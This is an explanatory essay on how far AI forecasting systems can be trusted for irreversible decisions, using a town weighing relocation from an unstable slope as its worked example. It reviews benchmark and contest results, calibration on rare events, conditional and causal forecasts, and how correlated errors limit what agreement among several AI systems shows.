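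People who review reasons can reject good forecasts as well as bad ones, because how persuasive an explanation is may not reflect whether it is true. Suppose a forecast puts the town on the right side of its threshold 80% of the time, and reviewers can either accept or reverse the resulting choice. Their review increases the share of right choices only if they are more than four times as likely to reverse a wrong choice as a right one. If the forecast is right 90% of the time, they must be more than nine times as likely. A better forecaster therefore needs reviewers who are better at telling right choices from wrong ones, or who intervene only on narrow grounds such as Lange's four.

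Reviews also take time. Suppose the council spends a month checking the forecast before it relocates anyone, with a one-in-ten chance of finding an error that lowers the probability of collapse to 5%. Staying would then cost 20 on average instead of the 100 for relocating, so the review has a one-in-ten chance of saving 80, which is worth about 8. Waiting adds an expected loss of 300 times the chance that the slope collapses during that month. If that chance is 0.2%, the expected loss is 0.6, and the review is well worth doing. If it is 5%, the expected loss is 15, and the council should move people first.

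The same problem comes up in arguments about AI. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects to giving "speculative" risks a low priority and to delaying preparation until a danger is close. For some dangers, the evidence that would satisfy every reasonable sceptic might arrive only with the disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this possibility, which is partly why they favour measures that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. For the town, these include drains and a second road out, but not relocation.

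Sometimes there is no time for a review. The captain of the Vincennes had known of the airliner for about four minutes when he ordered it shot down, too little time to go through a list of sources. An institution that expects such decisions has to examine the system beforehand, test it on similar cases and settle which outputs justify which actions. The people who approve those rules can then give the public their reasons, and the officer on duty only has to judge whether the rules were meant for the situation.

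## Whether AI forecasters are accurate on the questions that decide irreversible actions

The public record shows that AI forecasters now do very well on questions that resolve within weeks or months. There is much less evidence on questions like the town's, which are rare, slow to resolve or dependent on what the town itself does.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench contains dataset questions and market questions. A program generates the dataset questions from regularly updated figures, such as share prices and economic statistics. The market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, come from prediction platforms.

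In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, found several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best one, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then analyses their reasoning and gives the final forecast. The institute compared each system with the superforecasters and calculated a p-value, which is roughly the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Researchers usually call a difference real only if the p-value is below 0.05. A small difference in either direction would also fit the data, so the results don't prove that the systems are as accurate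 as superforecasters.

Harford reports overall Brier index scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models with no special tuning. Converted to Brier scores, the gap between superforecasters and the best AI systems is about 0.0006, and the gap between superforecasters and ordinary people is about 0.04.

AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July, 17 systems ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard. Looking up data and working out base rates helps in answering these questions, and machines do both quickly. The institute considers market questions a better test of judgement in some ways because they are often about novel events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions too.

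AI forecasters have improved faster than many people expected. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, presented an update of the benchmark in October 2025 and contrasted two guesses about when AI would match top human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver had said 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen one or two, but AI reached that level in about nine months.

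### The Metaculus contests

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares people and machines more directly by having its professional forecasters and a team of the best bots answer the same questions in the same months. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Wilson lists the bot team's average score against the professionals in each contest, where zero would mean they did equally well.

| Contest | Bot team's score | Clear win for the professionals? |
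|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The spring contest used 99 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals did better on 64% of them, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The 95% confidence interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots may have been slightly better than the professionals or somewhat worse. The best individual human forecasters are still ahead of the bots. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

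*Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, September 2026) reported that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, for the first time. Bots had held five of the top ten places in August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company and so has no obvious motive to play this down, still calls such results more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head competitions.

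These contests strongly support acting on the AI's probability for questions like the ones they included. If a council needs to know whether a supplier will go bankrupt by March, it has little reason to wait weeks for a panel of superforecasters.

### Objections to the claim of parity

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the most detailed case against the ForecastBench result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but readers can check its main points.

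Its first criticism is that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. It cites research showing that teams do better. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for the difficulty of the questions, but concedes that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, and in mid-October Harford wrote that more human forecasts were still being gathered.

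The Metaculus contests avoid this problem because both sides forecast at the same time, and they now show almost the same result. Good Judgment cited those contests in its own favour, saying the professionals had led "by a large margin" every quarter. That was true until mid-2025, but not in either 2026 contest.

The second complaint, about market prices, matters more to the town. ForecastBench gives forecasters a recent market price with each market question, and one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that someone who submitted only the price would have scored 70.9 on market questions in August. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. Of 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests,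 although Cassi's system and the superforecasters did beat it when tested on their own.

The superforecasters saw the prices too, so the comparison with AI is fair in that respect. But the scores show how well each forecaster improves on a market price, and the town's slope has no market. ForecastBench runs its own simpler models with and without the price. Dominus found that their typical score on market questions was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than answering 50% every time. The best systems have search tools that these models lack, so they would presumably do much better than 51.5. Still, the published market scores can't be assumed to carry over to a risk that no one is betting on.

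Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The AI only matched the market and, according to its written reasons, had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters, by Good Judgment's account, have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. The test is weak evidence about accuracy because it went back only to November 2024 and the Fed normally sets rates only eight times a year. It is more useful for showing what a council can learn from a forecaster's reasons, since a forecast based on a market price needs different checks from one based on a comparison group of slopes.

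### What recalibration adds

In Metaculus contests from the first half of 2025, Platt scaling, which corrects hedged forecasts, improved bots' average Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The yes-or-no improvement is more than a third of the gap between ordinary people and superforecasters on ForecastBench, though ForecastBench used different questions.

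A gain of that size can change whether an AI system or the human crowd appears more accurate. Phan and colleagues tested a system on 177 past Metaculus questions. Its Brier score was 0.0999 before the correction and 0.0934 after it, while the crowd scored 0.0952. Nobody applied the same correction to the crowd's forecasts. The system may also have come across some of the answers while searching, a risk with any test on past questions.

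The correction can make very low forecasts less accurate. With a = 1.5 and b = 0, the values that turn a raw 36% into 30%, a raw forecast of 1% becomes 0.1%. This is an improvement if the model's raw forecasts are too high at 1%, as they are at 36%, but if the 1% was already right, the corrected figure is ten times too low. A developer who chooses a and b for the best average score on ordinary questions would hardly notice, because errors this close to zero barely affect the Brier score.

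Some developers set a minimum forecast, such as 1%, which limits the damage to their score when something unlikely happens. But a council then can't tell whether a reported 1% means one chance in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

### Conditional forecasts

The most useful questions for the town are conditional, such as how likely the slope is to collapse if the town installs drains, and how likely a usable warning is to come first if the slope does collapse.

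Alexander reports that the AI systems that did badly on conditional questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's test about a year ago seemed not to fully understand what such a question was. The experts he spoke to expect gradual improvement. They wouldn't say whether today's systems are better or worse at this than an average smart person, but they thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters. The institute is working on a new benchmarking experiment that should measure this better in a few months. Several companies already sell conditional forecasts.

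The systems that did badly are old for this field, and current ones may be much better. Until somebody shows that they are, the town shouldn't rely on an AI to estimate the share of collapses that come with a usable warning, which determined whether monitoring was cheaper than relocating. Someone who prefers actions that still work if the forecast is wrong has an advantage here, because they can work out which action is better at each possible share without a forecast.

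### Causal questions and Freeciv

Even a perfect conditional forecast can make drains look harmful if towns mostly drain slopes that are already moving. Suppose a region has 200 slopes, and half of them are moving.

| | With drains | Without drains |
|---|---|---|
| Already moving | 24 of 80 collapse (30%) | 10 of 20 collapse (50%) |
| Not moving | 1 of 20 collapses (5%) | 8 of 80 collapse (10%) |
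| All slopes | 25 of 100 collapse (25%) | 18 of 100 collapse (18%) |

Drains reduce the risk on both kinds of slope here, but a forecaster asked only about slopes with and without drains would correctly put the risk at 25% with drains and 18% without.

The remedy is to ask separately about moving and still slopes. According to Alexander, forecasting researchers see a causal forecast as a combination of many conditional forecasts of this kind. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel, but an AI can work through them for a bit more money. At least one company tries something similar, though there are no studies of how well it works. Somebody also has to know which factors matter. If nobody had recorded which slopes were moving, only the misleading figures would be available.

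Causal forecasts are hard to test in the real world because only one version of events happens. If the town installs drains, nobody sees what would have happened to the slope without them. The Forecasting Research Institute addresses this by using Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which rival societies grow, trade and fight. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) describes how researchers can copy a saved game, change something in the copy, and let both versions play on. An AI forecasts what the change will do, and the researchers compare its forecast with what happened. They can also replay a game many times to see how often an outcome occurs, which would show directly whether a forecast of 1% should have been 0.1%.

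Alexander argues that the real world is harder to forecast than the game, but that accuracy might drop by a similar amount in both from ordinary to conditional to causal questions. Nobody has yet shown that the drops are similar. *CivWorldBench* (2026), another benchmark built on Freeciv, includes a warning that good performance on it does not validate policy recommendations for human societies. Testing in the game can reveal that a forecaster confuses causes with associations, but a forecaster that passes could still be wrong about real-world questions, such as those about drains.

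### The pace of AI progress

Good forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Alexander reports that earlier this summer, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem this year, one of the famous open problems in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI seems to have solved one in September, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). When more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a similar question in December 2024, their median estimate was about 2054.

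One surprise at 5% proves little, since such events should happen one time in twenty. But Todd's other examples, most of them human forecasts, were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion by July. Todd's own forecast was higher than most. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September.

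The record is mixed. Epoch AI, a research group, helped analyse the forecasts that 421 people made about AI in 2025. The median forecast for the FrontierMath benchmark was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecasters were also close on several other benchmarks and slightly too optimistic about one. But they expected three leading companies to have combined revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical and biological risk, which it did. They also overestimated how many Americans would call technology the country's most important problem.

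These misses are correlated. Todd thinks many of their own misses came from doubting that a faster trend, which began in 2024, would continue. A single wrong assumption can therefore make a group of forecasts too low for years, even if the forecasters are well calibrated on everything else. If heavier rain started to destabilise slopes across the region, forecasts based on the historical rate of collapse would probably be too low for every town.

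This is also a problem if the town waits for the forecast to reach a trigger before acting, because the forecast could rise too late. The town could rely on direct measurements and also set the trigger lower than the calculation suggests.

In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) studied how language models forecast quantities that grow faster and faster and may suddenly change course, as happens in finance and epidemics. The more capable models gave worse forecasts of the range of possible outcomes. Some slopes also accelerate before they fail. Nobody has shown that the finding applies to slopes, but it is a reason not to assume that a newer model will forecast them better.

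### Long horizons

No AI system has a track record on ten-year forecasts like the one the town needs. Metaculus's spring questions all resolved within about five months. ForecastBench adds a system to its main leaderboard 50 days after submission. The systems that match superforecasters are new, so nobody can score their ten-year forecasts until about 2036.

Asking today's model to forecast 2016 to 2026 as though it were still 2016 can overstate its accuracy, because the model may already know what happened. Other researchers had found that language models could match standard methods for forecasting US inflation when told to forecast from a point in the past. *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026) collected ChatGPT's inflation forecasts in real time and found them largely inaccurate and out of date. The paper tested a general-purpose chatbot, so specialised forecasters may do better,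 but a good score on past events isn't a substitute for a record of forecasts made in real time.

The town could instead split its question into ones about shorter periods. If the risk is constant, a 30% chance over ten years is about 3.5% a year or 0.3% a month. The town could then score a forecast every month, but each forecast would be about a very rare event.

The lack of a long record strengthens the case for delaying commitment. The town can use the AI to forecast next month's risk, which is closer to what the public tests measure, and leave the ten-year question open while the slope is monitored. Relocating today because of the 30% forecast requires assuming that the AI's accuracy over months extends to a decade.

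### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting offers the best evidence on how well an AI with an excellent average record predicts extreme events. AI weather models, which are not language models, learn from decades of past weather, while traditional models calculate the atmosphere's behaviour from physical equations.

*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compared several leading AI models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, with the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Although the AI models had beaten leading physics-based models on many standard tests, the physics-based model was more accurate on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models underestimated both how many records would occur and how extreme they would be,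 and their errors were larger when the weather broke the old record by a wider margin.

This is probably because record-breaking weather is outside the range the AI learnt from, whereas the physical equations still apply there. Newer AI models may have narrowed the gap. The danger for the town is a storm heavier than any in its records, and an AI trained on those records would be least reliable at forecasting one.

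This supports asking forecasters for their reasons. A geologist can't tell from a forecast of "2% this week" whether the forecaster is extrapolating, but can easily compare the expected rainfall with the previous record. If the expected rainfall is higher, the town should give more weight to a physical model of the slope.

### Why average scores hide errors on rare events

Suppose a storm is coming and the true chance that the slope will collapse during it is 1%. Closing the school for the day would be a loss of 2, and a collapse with children inside would be a loss of 400, so the town should close the school if the chance of collapse is above 2/400, or 0.5%. At 1%, the expected loss from keeping it open is 4, which is more than the loss from closing it. But if the AI forecasts 0.1%, the expected loss appears to be only 0.4, and the school stays open.

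The error raises the forecaster's expected Brier score by only (0.001 − 0.01)², or about 0.00008. The gap between superforecasters and the best AI on ForecastBench is about eight times as large, and even that gap is too small to be meaningful. If one test question in fifty were of this kind, the error would add less than 0.000002 to the forecaster's average score.

The logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, would help somewhat. In this example, the error raises the expected logarithmic penalty by about 25%, but the expected Brier penalty by less than 1%. With any score, a tester still needs enough cases to distinguish a bad forecaster from an unlucky one.

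The number of cases can be estimated. If events happen with frequency p and the tester wants to rule out a frequency that differs by d, the 95% margin of error is as small as d after about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

independent cases.

| True frequency | Frequency to rule out | Resolved cases needed | Events expected among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | About 80 | 24 rather than 16 |
| 1% | 0.5% | About 1,500 | 15 rather than 8 |

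A test of this size would still miss the error about half the time. Catching it 80% of the time would require nearly twice as many cases.

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of human crowds' forecasts on about a million resolved questions and contracts. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. AI forecasters may have different biases, but the study shows that forecasts can match outcomes overall across a very large record and still contain serious errors on the topics that matter most.

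The forecaster with the best average score may not give the most accurate probability of a rare disaster, because two forecasters with almost identical averages could differ tenfold on it. A town deciding whether to close a school, and unable to tell if the probability of disaster is 0.1% or 1%, could compare the largest expected regret of each choice across that range. Closing the school has an expected regret of at most 2. Keeping it open has an expected regret of 398 × p, where p is the probability of disaster. This reaches almost 4 at the top of the range, so the town should close the school. If the town could narrow the range to between 0.1% and 0.4%, the largest expected regret of keeping the school open would be 1.6, and it should stay open.

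### A test that would settle more of the question

The most useful test for the town would be on slopes. Researchers would need to watch about 80 slopes for ten years to tell a true ten-year risk of 30% from one of 20%. If the risk is constant from year to year, they could instead watch about 770 slopes for one year, to tell the equivalent annual risks of 3.5% and 2.2% apart. One wet winter could affect all the slopes in a region at once, so the sample would have to cover several countries or years and would probably have to be larger.

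Researchers would record the AI's forecasts before the year began and get forecasts for the same slopes from geologists and physical models. In some runs, they could also hide any published hazard rating from the AI, as ForecastBench does with market prices, to see how much the AI adds. To test conditional forecasts, they would have the AI forecast each slope's chance of collapse with and without drains. If a government had money to drain only half of the slopes, it could choose them by lottery, which would make the two groups similar. Researchers could then compare the difference in how often the two groups collapsed with the effect the AI had forecast.

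Much of the data needed to check low probabilities in general may already exist. ForecastBench has more than 3,000 resolved market questions, and Dominus found that about half had market prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. Researchers could check how often events happened when AI forecasters gave them about a 1% chance. However, these questions cover many subjects, and the forecasters usually saw a market price. Even if the AI did well on them, the town would not know whether the AI's 1% forecast for a slope was right. Splitting the questions by subject would leave too few cases in each.

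Hospitals see enough patients to test forecasts on a much larger scale, but when doctors withdraw a patient's life support, no one can learn whether the patient would have recovered. A decision to strike a nuclear power has no close precedents on which to score forecasts, so an institution would have to decide how much to trust the forecast without that evidence.

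## Whether agreement among several AI systems adds assurance

An institution with no scored forecasts on cases like its own might ask several AI systems the same question and see whether they agree. Suppose the town buys forecasts from five companies, and all five put the chance of a collapse within ten years at about 30%. The council may treat these as five separate opinions, even though together they provide little more evidence than one forecast would.

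### The effective number of forecasters

Averaging forecasts helps because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose each system's forecast typically misses the best achievable probability by 10 percentage points and is as likely to be too high as too low. If the errors are unrelated, the average of five forecasts typically misses by 10/√5, or about 4.5 points. If all five systems make the same error, the average still misses by 10 points.

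Real systems are somewhere in between. If N forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ, together they carry as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. This is the effective number of forecasters. The formula comes from survey sampling, where a pollster learns less from ten people on one street than from ten people across the country.

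| Correlation of errors | Five forecasters count as | Forty forecasters count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 40 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

At a correlation of 0.77, the average of five forecasts still misses by about 9 points. The town's 30% is only 5 points above its action threshold of 25%. If errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the best achievable figure is below the threshold is about 31% with one forecast, 29% with five at that correlation, and 13% with five independent forecasts.

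### Three models on 568 questions

The figure of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which used 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that resolved between 2019 and 2025. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each from a different company, for a probability on each question. The models saw the question and its background but had no search tools. Spiro then subtracted the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from each forecast and compared the errors.

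The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Removing the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the average correlation. All three models also overestimated the chance of events, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters, which would make five people worth between two and four independent ones.

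These models are old by the field's standards, and Spiro used only one prompt. Current systems that search the web might differ more from one another because they read different articles, or less because they all find the same ones.

A more basic difficulty is that Spiro compares every forecast with the same chance outcome. Two ideal forecasters might both correctly give a slope a 30% chance of collapse. Both would then have an error of −0.7 if it collapses and +0.3 if it holds. Over many slopes, their errors would be perfectly correlated, so the formula would count them as one forecaster even though neither had made a mistake. A correlation of 0.77 therefore doesn't by itself prove that the models share a bias.

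Spiro's other figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the correlation is due to chance. On the 414 questions without likely leaks, the three models' Brier scores averaged 0.234, and Metaculus's human crowd scored 0.100. Chance that nobody could have foreseen can't account for more than about 0.100 of the models' score, since the crowd faced the same chance. If the models' own errors were unrelated, the correlation would then be at most about 0.100/0.234, or 0.43. On these questions it was 0.78. Taking out the part due to chance leaves a correlation between the models' own errors of about

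(0.78 × 0.234 − 0.100) / (0.234 − 0.100) ≈ 0.6,

or more if chance accounts for less than 0.100. At 0.6, five systems count as about 1.5 forecasters, and no number of them exceeds 1.7. This is better than 1.2, but still far from five.

Some of that shared error probably comes from missing information, because people in the crowd could follow the news and the models couldn't. Search would help with this, but all five systems would still miss the papers about the abandoned mine, which none of them can find online.

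### Repeated runs, mixed families and shared wrong answers

When questions have fixed right answers, chance doesn't affect which answer turns out to be correct. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on the answers to questions about common misconceptions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made the ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. Accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% in markets of 5 to 40 copies.

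Across four families of small models, using models from different families instead of repeated runs of the same model lowered the correlation from 0.68 to 0.40. Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.40 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

Begin and colleagues traced much of the similarity between runs to preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards the answers people prefer. This training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one pair of otherwise comparable models, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger pair. The finding helps explain why running one model many times adds so little assurance, but it doesn't show that preference training also makes different companies' models alike.

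The models in the main experiments were far smaller than those behind today's best forecasters, and the questions weren't about future events. The test also probably exaggerates the correlation, because it uses questions that many people get wrong, and models learn from what people write.

The broadest evidence comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. On another set, mostly with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies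 and had different architectures.

Random choice is a weak baseline because good multiple-choice questions include a tempting wrong answer, which people would often choose too. The study also measures how often models share a particular mistake on settled questions, and this can't be converted into a correlation between their probabilities for future events. Its most important result for the town is that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, each new generation of forecasters may be better individually but less useful as checks on one another.

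*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), by contrast, found that models' forecasts differed substantially even when the models received identical news and market data. Two models from the same family, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, were among the furthest apart. But different forecasts can still have related errors. If the papers about the mine would raise the correct probability to 60%, forecasts of 20% and 40% differ, but both are too low because neither system took those papers into account.

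### Why ensembles still improve scores

Combining forecasts improves accuracy. Alur and colleagues found that averaging ten runs of their system lowered its Brier score on one ForecastBench question set from 0.1182 for a single run to 0.1140. Adding a supervising model that searches for evidence on points of disagreement lowered the score further, to 0.1125.

In Metaculus's spring 2026 contest, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Larger teams did worse because each added bot came from further down the rankings. Of the prizewinning bot makers surveyed after the previous autumn's tournament, 86% combined forecasts in some way.

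These gains are compatible with highly correlated errors. For any group of forecasts, there is an exact relationship, which Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use to explain their results:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the forecasts − spread of the forecasts,

where the spread is the average squared distance of each forecast from the group's average. Any disagreement therefore makes the average more accurate than the typical member. But the spread contains only the errors that the members don't share.

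Suppose five systems give the town forecasts of 20%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%. The variance of these forecasts is 0.005, so their average has a Brier score 0.005 better than the systems' mean score, whatever happens to the slope. If the mine makes the correct figure 60%, the average forecast of 30% has an expected score (0.3 − 0.6)², or 0.09, worse than a forecast of 60%, and averaging removes none of that error.

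Alur and colleagues gained 0.0042 by averaging ten runs, which implies that single runs typically differed from their long-run average by about 7 percentage points. Averaging ten runs removes nine tenths of the variance between runs, and any number of further runs would gain at most about another 0.0005. The rest of the score comes from chance and from errors that every run shares. An improvement of 0.0042 is several times the gap between superforecasters and the best AI on ForecastBench, so developers have good reason to want it, but it is far too small to justify treating ten runs as ten independent forecasters.

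It can be hard to tell whether a system succeeded because it mixed models, as with Cassi's system, the top AI forecaster on ForecastBench. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, describe an earlier version that combined o3 and GPT-5, both from OpenAI. It tied with a system from xAI that averaged eight forecasts from one model. Cassi gained nearly 0.01 by comparing its forecasts with market prices and reviewing large differences, about twice what Alur and colleagues gained from ten runs. That comparison can't be made for the slope, because it has no market price.

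### Which forecasters add the most

Aitchison and colleagues, who build forecasting systems at the company Mantic, tested which models are worth combining. They took 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament and five models, and scored every permitted way of choosing five forecasts. The best combination used two forecasts from a model they had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

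Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but leaving it out of the combination lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where a 50% forecast earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other. The researchers chose the best combination on the same questions they used to score it, which somewhat inflates its score, and 113 questions is a small sample.

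Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, found a similar pattern with 15 models that had no search tools. Douven used older questions to train a simple statistical formula that weighted the models' forecasts, then tested it on 94 questions that had resolved after all the models' training data ended. The formula gave more weight to models whose errors were less like the others', while a model's own accuracy had almost no effect on its weight. It gave nine models negative weights, so a high forecast from one of them lowered the combined probability.

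The plain average of the 15 models scored 0.313 on those 94 questions, worse than answering 50% every time. The weighted formula scored 0.241, slightly better than answering 50%. When models are wrong in the same direction, their average can be confident and very inaccurate. The town couldn't use the weighted formula, since it would need many past slope forecasts to estimate the weights, but it can avoid treating fifteen similar forecasts as strong evidence.

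Results from the wider field are less encouraging about mixing models. Metaculus surveyed its bot makers after the spring contest and found no significant relationship between a bot's score and either combining several forecasts or using several models. Mixing doesn't appear to be an easy way to win, but the survey is too weak to show that it's useless, because it compared only 42 bots and didn't separate makers who mixed models well from those who did it badly.

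### What the town can learn from agreement

Suppose each of five systems gives a forecast on the correct side of the town's action threshold 80% of the time. If their errors were independent and all five agreed, the chance that they were right would be 99.9%. Now suppose that half the time all five follow the same source, and so are right or wrong together, and otherwise their errors are independent. The correlation between any two systems' errors is then 0.5, and when all five agree, the chance that they are right is about 85%, only 5 points higher than for one system alone.

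It would therefore be a mistake to judge how far to trust the forecasts by how close together they are. If the five forecasts run from 28% to 32%, a council can't conclude that the true figure is above 25%, because all five could be 10 points too high and still be just as close together.

Disagreement is more useful than agreement. Douven cites Reia and Fontanari's analysis of forecasting data, which found that groups whose estimates differed more also had larger errors on average. The improvements from Alur and colleagues' supervising model also come from cases of disagreement.

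Suppose four systems give the town 20% and a fifth gives 60%, because only the fifth found an old mining map. The town would relocate if it used the average, 28%, but stay if it used the median, 20%. Neither figure is much use, because the right answer depends on whether the mine runs under the slope, which somebody can check. Disagreement matters most when the forecasts fall on both sides of the threshold, as they do here. If one system gave 5% and another 15%, both would be below the threshold, and the town wouldn't yet need to know which was right.

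### Getting forecasts that are more independent

The easiest mistake to avoid is buying forecasts from five companies that all use the same model. The ten highest-placed makers who answered Metaculus's spring survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later OpenAI model in their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. Companies with different names and search tools could easily share a model, so the town should ask each one which models it uses.

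Begin and colleagues found that choosing models from different families helps on average, but the town can't assume that two models will make different errors just because they come from different families. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that a model from Google's Gemma family and a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

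Measuring the correlation between past forecast errors is safer. About 100 resolved questions are enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.4 from one of 0.77, far fewer than the town would need to check a 1% forecast. Where a good market price exists, comparing the forecasts with the price is better than comparing them with the outcome, because this removes most of the random variation that made Spiro's figure hard to interpret. But an error in the price would then look like an error the forecasters share.

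There is some evidence, though not from forecasting, that such measurements carry over to new questions. Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, used the correlation between models' errors, adjusted for the models' accuracy, to help predict how much a pair of models would gain from combining their answers. With settings fixed on one set of science questions, the predictions ranked the gains well on digital forensics tasks (rank correlation 0.84) and less well on other science questions (0.51).

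Changing the prompt can help a little. Begin and colleagues gave their ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, and the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. Making the copies' outputs more random lowered the correlation about as much but led to more wrong answers. Assigning roles can't supply a fact missing from all the evidence.

The town should therefore vary the evidence too. It might give one system the drilling survey and rainfall records, and have another search for accounts of similar slopes. Each system might be less accurate because it would know less, but the two would be less likely to repeat the same mistaken news story. None of the studies above measured how much this lowers the correlation. Once the town has the separate forecasts, it should give all the evidence to one system for a final forecast, so that no fact is left out of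 the decision.

The best addition to an AI forecast is probably a forecast made by a different kind of method. On 1,610 questions from an active prediction market, Alur and colleagues' AI system was less accurate than the market price, scoring 0.126 against 0.111 (lower is better), but a weighted average of the two scored 0.106. On an easier set of questions, where the system was more accurate than the price, adding the price didn't help.

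For the slope, the other method could be a physical model that calculates how much water the ground can hold before it slides. The model could be badly wrong about the strength of the rock, but nothing in a newspaper would affect its result. Agreement between the model and the AI would add very little assurance if the AI had already read the model's hazard rating, so the town should withhold the rating from the AI until it has made its forecast.

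### How much independence is possible

The studies so far leave wide uncertainty about how strongly the errors of well-chosen systems are correlated. If the correlation is 0.2, five systems are equivalent to nearly three independent forecasters, and unanimous agreement would be a serious reason for confidence. If it is 0.6, the five are equivalent to about one and a half independent forecasters.

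A better test would compare current forecasters that use search tools, on questions whose outcomes are not yet known. Researchers would compare pairs of forecasters that share both the model and the evidence, only the model, only the evidence, or neither. The results would show how much of the correlation comes from what the systems read and how much from how they were trained. Applying a physical or statistical method to the same questions would show how much more independence an institution gains by going beyond language models.

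To separate shared errors from chance, the researchers would also need to know the correct probability of each outcome. They could find it by replaying games of Freeciv, or use bookmakers' odds on sports matches, which are a good approximation. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) recorded forecasts from seven models for all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup, with and without web search, and published the data, so anyone could use the odds to estimate and compare the models' errors.

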